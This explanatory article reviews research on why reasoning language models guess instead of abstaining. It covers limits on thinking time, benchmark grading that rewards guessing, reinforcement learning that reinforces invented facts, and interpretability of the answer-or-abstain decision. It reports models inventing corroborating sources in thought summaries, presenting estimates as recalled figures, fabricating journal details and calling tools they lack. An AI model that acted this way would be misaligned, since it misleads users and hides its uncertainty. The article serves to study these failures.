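Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded, thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for those from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from popular ones. But extra thinking time has limits. When Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly long filler, its performance on SimpleQA improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

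A model can also use thinking to compare possible answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to produce an answer that they can pick out of a multiple-choice list. Listing candidates in a chain of thought probably turns some recall questions into easier recognition questions.

The candidate answers in a single chain of thought are not independent, because the model can see the earlier ones as it writes each new one. Zhao and colleagues instead had five models answer each question up to 15 separate times and took each model's majority answer. This reduced wrong answers in every model, by 8 points in GPT-5 mini and more than 15 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, although accuracy barely rose in most of them. On SimpleQA, 73.9% of the GPT-5 mini replies that were no longer wrong had become abstentions. Separate attempts seem to expose a guess better than one long attempt, which may repeat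 it.

Finally, a model can use thinking to derive a fact from others. One FRAMES question asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, reached the limit and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. It could already recall her birth year and the order of the prime ministers, and needed only enough tokens to combine them.

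### Why thinking cannot supply a fact the model never learned

Recalling, comparing and deriving all work on information that the model already has. Zhao and colleagues express this limit with a chain:

A → p̂ → T → R̂

Here A is the true answer, p̂ is the trained model, T is everything the model writes while it thinks, and R̂ is its final answer. The true answer can influence the final answer only through the model, and the model's only source of information about it was training. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

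I(A; R̂) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; p̂)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, for a given question. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the trained model does, however long the model thinks.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate. If a question has m equally likely answers, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

1 − (I(A; p̂) + log 2) / log m

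For a birthday that the model never learned, I(A; p̂) is zero and m, the number of possible answers, is 365, so the minimum error rate is about 88%. The actual error rate is higher, because a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The formula holds at any level of reasoning effort and counts an abstention as an error.

The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is the share it attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts. If a model attempts one in ten unknown birthdays at low effort and six in ten at high effort, its wrong answers rise from about 10% to about 60%. The inequality explains why the additional attempts fail, but it does not predict whether the model will guess, and Zhao and colleagues leave open why longer thinking makes some models attempt more.

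Longer thinking helps when a model can search, because search brings in new information. On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

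Many measured values, unlike birthdays, can be partly worked out by reasoning, so a model can narrow down the range without being able to determine the value. It may then estimate the value and present the estimate as a known figure.

### How an estimate becomes a known figure

This example and its numbers are invented. A chemist asks a reasoning model for the melting point of an obscure mixed oxide. Only one laboratory has measured it, and it reported 1,385 °C in a thesis that was not in the model's training data.

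The model begins with related materials, writing that two similar oxides melt at 1,450 °C and 1,590 °C. This is a sensible start if both figures are right, but the model may also have made them up. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA, chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On a set of simpler template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

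Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Yu and colleagues also compared chains of thought for the same question. The gap shrank but remained. They point out that this comparison still does not isolate the effect of a false fact, which would require inserting one into a chain of thought.

Invented premises are also common when the missing information is visual. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models pairs of simulated physics videos in which one video hid or cut off the outcome. They classified about 100 confabulations from each of six models and found that 87–99% relied on observations that were not in the video. These results show that models readily fill a gap with invented evidence, but because every case involved video, they don't show how often models do so with chemical data.

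The model next places the unknown oxide between its two relatives, adjusts slightly for a heavier metal and writes "probably around 1,520 °C". So far its method is reasonable. "Roughly 1,500 °C, estimated from similar oxides" would be a useful answer, although the estimate is more than 100 degrees too high.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted its uncertainty and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it began in much the same way, but then decided to approximate and settled on 2005. The correct year was 1993. The model had also written that the fellowships began in 2001, which wrongly ruled out the correct year.

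In the constructed example, the model now goes back to check its estimate and drops the word "probably". It compares 1,520 °C with the two related oxides and finds that it fits. But the estimate came from those oxides, so the check tests nothing. The model then writes that it recalls a published value of 1,520 °C.

gpt-oss-20b did much the same with Mylopoulos. "Maybe" became "fairly sure" as the model described entries that it imagined on his CV and in an official list of fellows. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As evidence, they report that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain of thought at low effort but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort chains were over eight times as long. Measured in tokens, the wrong answer probably appeared later, not earlier. The more telling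 finding is that it recurred more often afterwards, frequently with invented supporting details.

*AbstentionBench* found that models can also write down a doubt and still leave it out of the answer. In *TRAPSBench*, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL had the highest rate of this, at 24% of its confabulations. It abstained on 29% of the unanswerable videos and questions, while the version without thinking abstained on 38%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with thinking on.

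Instructions affected GPT-5's abstention rate more than reasoning effort did. It abstained on 9% of the unanswerable cases at medium effort and 10% at high effort. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 57% at both settings. Models may therefore express some doubts they would otherwise leave out if the prompt invites them to.

Finally, the model answers that the melting point is 1,520 °C. The chemist asked for a number, and a plain number fits the question better than a range with a caveat. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested how models behave when what they know does not fit the request. The study asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, although much of the best work in computer science is published at conferences.

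Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and listed real conference papers and preprints, which made up 75% of GPT-5.2's records and 66% of Gemini's. With reasoning, these shares fell to 13% and 26%. But the share of records that falsely presented a real paper as a journal article rose from 4.8% to 10.8% in GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% in Gemini. In one case, a reasoning model moved a well-known conference paper to an engineering journal and invented the volume, issue and page numbers.

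With reasoning, the number of records with accurate details rose from 140 to 166 out of 250 in GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 in Gemini. The prompt required ten records with every field filled in, so the models could not admit a gap without disobeying it. Niimi's results show that reasoning can distort known facts to fit a request, but he did not examine the chains of thought, so they don't show how this happens.

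### What a reader can notice

A chemist who sees only "1,520 °C" has no sign that the number is an estimate, because it is precise and fits what a chemist would know about similar materials. Altered facts are especially hard to catch because a quick check often seems to confirm them. Someone who looks up the title of a misattributed paper in Niimi's study will find that the paper exists, and will discover the error only by checking the journal details.

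Repeating the question in a new conversation, the usual way to expose a guess, may fail here too. If the model recalls the same two oxides and makes the same adjustment, it will give 1,520 °C again.

A careful reader can learn much more from the full chain of thought. In the Mylopoulos example, it contained several candidate years, repeated doubts and imagined sources, but no retrieved document. Models can also often identify a gap partway through their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five open reasoning models on maths problems that lacked necessary information or made no sense. Although the prompt invited them to say "I don't know", they did so on only 17% to 54% of these problems. In some replies, the models made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

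The researchers then interrupted the failed chains of thought at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that had never finished, the model could correctly abstain at one of these points, and it could often explain what was wrong with the problem. However, a model is less likely to notice that it lacks an unpublished melting point, because nothing in the question shows that the fact is missing.

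Users often can't see the full chain of thought. Yu and colleagues distinguish between systems that show all of it, a summary or nothing. They note that readers can't tell from a summary what happened in the steps it leaves out.

A thought summary can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the size of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. With a small thinking budget, it used up the budget and said that it didn't know. With twice the budget, it answered $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000. Its thought summary described several news organisations and court records that agreed on the figure, but the model had no access to search and had made up these checks. A reader who didn't know this would probably trust the wrong answer more after reading the summary.

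Even a complete chain of thought can omit some of the model's useful computation. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, a model that wrote meaningless filler in place of its reasoning was more accurate than the same model with reasoning off. A chain of thought that expresses no doubt is therefore not proof that the model knew the answer.

The chemist can still look for an outside source, but a failed search would not show that the figure is wrong. A correct melting point from an obscure thesis could look the same as an invented one to someone who can't find the thesis. Yu and colleagues recommend marking a claim as unknown instead of false when the search fails.

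## Why does training reward a guess over "I don't know"?

Longer thinking can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but this limit doesn't explain why the model guesses instead of abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

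### Pretraining and arbitrary facts

The OpenAI paper shows why a model that learns only from true statements will still produce some false ones. It compares producing valid statements with telling valid statements from invalid ones. Producing them is at least as hard, because a model that never produces an invalid statement has in effect learned to reject every invalid one.

To make this exact, the researchers imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. It gives every possible statement a probability, so a simple rule can label a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A model that seldom produces errors keeps nearly all of them below this threshold and so classifies well. A model that classifies badly must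 therefore produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the model produced such statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions.

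Suppose some people's birthdays never appear in the training text. For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the lower bound on the error rate is close to 100%. A calibrated base model that gives dates for these people will almost always be wrong.

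Real training text mentions some birthdays many times, some once and some never. For this case, the researchers prove a theorem about arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one right answer, random and independent of every other answer, and only one way to write it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

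error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a sample occur only once, the next example has about a 20% chance of being something new. A base model could memorise every birthday it had seen and still get about 20% of new questions wrong, because those questions would be about people it had never come across.

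The 20% floor in the paper's birthday example applies only in the limit of very large data sets. With a million training examples about birthdays, the term for the number of dates subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the term for sample size subtracts 11.8, leaving a guaranteed minimum error rate of 7.7% for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million examples, the minimum rises to 18%. The paper also shows that some calibrated algorithm can keep its errors down to roughly the singleton rate, so the floor cannot be much higher.

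Some of the assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real training text contains errors and states facts in many ways, and the researchers expect both to raise the error rate. They also assume that users' questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data, which they admit is unrealistic.

The theorem does not make confabulation inevitable. As the researchers point out, a program with a calculator and a table of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output would look nothing like the training text. Post-training can likewise move a model away from its training text and towards abstention.

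Critics have focused on an earlier version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error term in one form of this bound grows with the size of the training corpus, so the bound guarantees nothing for a large enough corpus. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities are. *Innovation* therefore separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim about how often it must do so.

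The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because its sample-size term shrinks as the data grow, but it requires answers to be random and independent. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but partly derivable facts such as melting points fit less well.

### What binary grading rewards

Post-training could teach a base model to admit what it doesn't know, but confident errors persist. The OpenAI paper attributes this mainly to binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

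In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies on a ten-point scale, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing earns a higher expected score than declining to answer, even when a model has no information about the answer. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a random pick on a four-option test such as MMLU earns 0.25 points on average, while declining earns nothing.

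The OpenAI paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

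| Chance of being right | Binary grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a birthday guess) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model that is 30% sure loses 1.8 points on average by guessing. This uses the penalty of 3 given by the paper's formula. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The column for t = 0.5 shows the net score.

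Some Indian entrance exams already penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. The researchers' new proposal is that the test should state the threshold. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model scores best under a harsh penalty and a bold one under a mild penalty, so no imperfect model is best overall. If the test states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

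They want to add these thresholds to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, because one more hallucination test would have little influence alongside hundreds that reward guessing. When SimpleQA is scored only on accuracy, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often.

### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

A leaderboard doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI's article acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and Ravikumar distinguishes their effect on which models developers release from the training rewards that change a model. But reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses binary grading as its reward, so this kind of grading can also change the weights.

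In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding correct final answers. Before and after training, they gave each model unanswerable questions, told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, and counted how often it did. All four models said it less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

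They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, and gave one point for "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition. In one, the model must find which number was erased from a list of consecutive numbers, given the average of the rest but not where the list starts. After ordinary training, a model assumed a length for the list and answered 37. After the mixed training, it noted that both the start and length were unknown and said that it didn't know.

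The table compares the models after ordinary training and after mixed training.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

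The smallest model refused about 90% of the time only once 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

This is good evidence that the reward matters, because the researchers changed only a small part of the training and refusals changed enormously. It is weaker evidence about missing facts, because the factual questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and every test of answerable questions was in mathematics or physics. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions would still answer ordinary ones.

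The reward is also zero for saying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, refusing has a higher expected reward only if the question is more than 30% likely to be unanswerable. A question about a real person's birthday clearly has an answer, so even the modified reward favours a guess.

### How the reward reaches the guess

GRPO, a common training algorithm, shows how binary rewards can discourage abstention. The model writes several answers to each question. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

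Suppose a model writes eight answers and only one is right. The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38, whether it is a confabulation or an honest "I don't know". If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Questions about completely unknown facts create little direct pressure to guess, because eight guesses at a birthday include the right date only about 2% of the time. The pressure comes mostly from questions that the model sometimes gets right. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the habit of guessing then spreads to questions it can't answer.

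Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give a different account of why rewarding correct final answers leads to hallucination. First, they argue that such rewards make training unstable when the model is rarely right. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the training update is proportional to p(1 − p). This quantity shrinks as p falls, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the variance they call extremely high for small p is high only relative to the average update. The standard deviation equals the average update at p = 0.5 and is about ten times as large at p = 0.01.

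They also argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and that this randomness raises the risk of hallucination. In practice, a training run may not preserve that much variety. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward and therefore no signal to change, so training can leave it confidently wrong.

None of these arguments covers abstention. A model that always says "I don't know" also receives no reward and no signal, so training wouldn't change its behavior either. Li and Ng's theory helps explain why training fails to correct a false answer, but the GRPO arithmetic better explains why a model would come to prefer guessing.

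Their comparisons of existing models gave mixed results. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of questions truthfully, while its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0%. But OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, which gives two answers to choose from, a small distilled reasoning model scored 11.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ignorance alone would not produce such a low score, so the model may have failed to answer in the expected format.

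Li and Ng found that changing the reward helped. They added a score for each sentence of the chain of thought, positive if the supplied evidence supported it and negative if the evidence contradicted it. A 7-billion-parameter base model trained this way improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school maths. The method needs a source to check each sentence against, so it only works for facts that the trainers can look up.

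### Invented tools

Reasoning training can also make a model call software tools that it doesn't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this with SimpleToolHalluBench, which gives a model a request but either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The model should respond that it can't do the task.

Reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks made models invent tools more often. Training on mathematics alone also increased invented tool use, so practice at calling tools could not fully explain the increase. Models also invented tools more often after learning to reason by imitating another model's output, or when an optional reasoning mode was turned on. Further tests linked the increase more closely to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general or to a loss of instruction-following ability.

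Ravikumar attributes the mathematics result to the reward. A model that earns points only for producing a number learns always to produce one, and the habit carries over to requests it should decline. This fits the rise after mathematics training. The reward is a less obvious explanation for the effect of switching reasoning on, because the switch involves no training. However, models may have learned the habit mainly in their reasoning mode.

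A missing tool also differs from a missing fact because the model can check the prompt to see which tools it has. A model that invents a tool has ignored this evidence, which suggests that its tendency to produce something is strong enough to persist even when the gap is visible.

### Inventions that earn a reward

Rewards for correct final answers can also teach a model false facts. A chain of thought may contain an invented claim and still end in the right answer, and the reward then reinforces the whole chain. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that first places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects itself and names the mountain correctly.

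They trained six open reasoning models on 3,609 questions from each of two data sets, one about stories the models had learned in an extra round of pretraining and one of general trivia. They extracted false statements from chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. They then tracked how often the models chose the false option as training went on.

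On average, the models chose their rewarded invented answers 4.83 percentage points more often after the relevant training step than just before it. The rise was only 0.17 points for invented answers to questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, so a general increase in confidence is unlikely to explain the result. The models also became much more likely to generate their rewarded answers in free text.

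Correcting the mistake in the chain of thought did not help. On the trivia questions, models memorised claims they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they had not. The effect also lasted through a second round of training, and a common penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point.

Harder questions produced stronger memorisation, probably because GRPO reinforces a correct answer more when fewer of the sampled answers are correct, an explanation Atmakuru and Goyal also propose. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are right, each has an advantage of only +0.38. Any invented fact in the only correct answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a correct answer to an easy question. The model is also most likely to lack the needed fact on the hardest questions.

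To test abstention, the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". After the invention had earned a reward, the models chose this option less often, by 7.23 percentage points on average. The fall ranged from about 4 points to almost 18. The models showed no consistent fall for inventions that had earned no reward.

These effects are modest for a single invention, but 25–55% of the sentences in the models' chains of thought contained a false fact, so there was a lot to memorise. In the abstention test, "None of the above" was always the correct answer, so a model that stopped choosing it had become worse at rejecting a particular falsehood, but not necessarily less willing to say "I don't know" to an open question. One language model, GPT-4.1-mini, both extracted the claims and judged whether they were false, so errors in its judgement would affect both steps.

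### Is scoring the whole explanation?

Some models abstain less after training that involves no right-or-wrong reward. In *AbstentionBench*, the two reasoning models that lost most of their tendency to abstain had been trained on example chains of thought, and Tülu 3's largest fall in abstention came during supervised fine-tuning. Right-or-wrong rewards may still have had an indirect effect, because DeepSeek R1, which supplied some of the examples, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But imitation alone may be enough to teach models to guess.

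*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that the OpenAI paper covers both a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but does not separate their effects by experiment. The 2026 study does so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but an honest answer would differ between them.

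*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests another explanation, that reasoning models hallucinate more because their reinforcement learning concentrates on mathematics and code and overlooks factual accuracy. In its experiments, a model rewarded only for accuracy could raise its score by giving less relevant answers, so the researchers also rewarded detail and relevance. Neglect of factual accuracy and binary grading are compatible explanations, but they imply different remedies. If neglect is the cause, training on factual questions should help, but Atmakuru and Goyal found that such training can teach false facts when the reward covers only the final answer.

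Song and colleagues' before-and-after comparison comes close to the matched test that Yu and colleagues say the field lacks, since each model starts from the same weights and the training data differ in one respect. However, it measures refusal of unanswerable questions, not factual reliability.

Some reasoning models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini and o1, abstain often, which is the most obvious difficulty for any claim that reinforcement learning itself causes guessing. The OpenAI paper's argument allows for this because it is about the scoring rule. Reinforcement learning can reward abstention as easily as punish it, and Song and colleagues restored most refusals by changing a tenth of the training problems. Ravikumar credits honesty training with narrowing the gap in released models.

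OpenAI's article says that, under the company's guidelines for model behaviour, admitting uncertainty is better than making a confident error, but it doesn't say which change in training made gpt-5-thinking-mini so much more cautious than o4-mini. The same public benchmarks rewarded guessing when OpenAI developed both models, so they cannot explain the difference.

Scoring may still have contributed to the improvement. Ravikumar notes that only three of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero when they introduced AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder edition. Developers may have responded to a prominent test that penalised guessing, but newer models also know more, which raises their scores even if they guess just as readily.

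## What happens inside a model that guesses instead of abstaining?

When a model guesses at a fact it lacks, the network may contain no sign that anything is missing, or it may contain such a sign and produce an answer anyway. The first problem calls for better ways of detecting missing facts, while the second calls for better use of that detection in deciding whether to answer. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes before it produces its first word.

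### Reading and changing internal signals

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer adds its own values to those numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. The further the list points in the direction for, say, positive sentiment, the more strongly the model represents the text as positive.

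The simplest way to find a direction is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on these lists using labelled examples, such as answerable and unanswerable questions. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction, or feature, represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

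A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the list while the model is running:

x′ = x + α · d

Here x is the list, d is the direction and α sets the strength of the change, which researchers call steering. If steering with a direction makes a model decline a question it would otherwise have answered, that direction can influence the decision.

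### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs taken from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

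Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The separation was clearest in the middle layers.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline far less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

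These features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused a mechanism formed during pretraining. The unknown-name direction also weakened the attention heads (parts that move information between words) that normally fetch facts about a name, so it affects recall as well as refusal.

The model's answers about its own knowledge were less reliable than these signals. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given name, the smaller model tended towards "yes" even for unknown names.

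The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, although they acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. This is the closest of their tests to a fact absent from training, but it covers unfamiliar names, not missing details about familiar ones.

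### A default of not answering

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how such signals interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers built a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features and mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then tested these maps by changing the features in the original model.

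In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. When they ran it as a plain text predictor, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In its assistant role, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the second case, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so declining appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened the group's activity. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but too weakly to prevent the apology.

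In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened these features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

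This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and an author of the study, it said it could not name one with confidence. Some of the known-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

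The misfire may explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' tests guessed more about obscure real works than about fictitious ones. A few mentions of a name in the training data may be enough to suppress the default refusal without supplying the answer. The same could happen if a filter removed the details of a subject from the training data but left its name.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They often had to change features by far more than their normal range to get an effect. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

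### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same decision across many more questions. It tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers compiled a list of 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin:

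Δ = (highest score among answering tokens) − (highest score among abstaining tokens)

A positive margin means the model favors answering over abstaining. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

The margin helped predict whether a question could be answered. For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and benchmarks (a mean AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

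Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, but their per-model figures show that the models also abstained on about 29% of the answerable questions. The two groups of margins overlap, so a stricter cut-off would prevent some unsupported answers but cause more needless abstentions.

### Where the push to answer comes from

The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. To find the components that matter most, the researchers gave each candidate a dial that could turn its output down. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the dials to open and, separately, to close. They classed components whose dials stayed open despite the push to close as commitment-promoting, and those whose dials stayed closed despite the push to open as abstention-promoting.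 Across models, the two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. On unanswerable questions, the running total leaned towards answering through roughly the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model abstained. When the model abstained, the total then fell sharply. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to tip towards abstaining.

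For example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single feed-forward layer about two-thirds of the way through the model added 8.27 to the margin. Several later components pushed towards abstaining, but the final margin was still 7.94, and the model answered "Yes".

The researchers also amplified each group of components. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying them 100-fold had little lasting effect on unsupported answers in most models. Strongly amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated needless abstentions.

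Switching off the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, which fits less well with the other results. 31.7% of test questions changed from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The labels partly explain this, because they depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on which way it pushes. A component that always pushes towards answering can count as abstention-promoting if it pushes harder on unanswerable questions. The running totals are therefore better evidence than the component names for an early push and a weak late correction.

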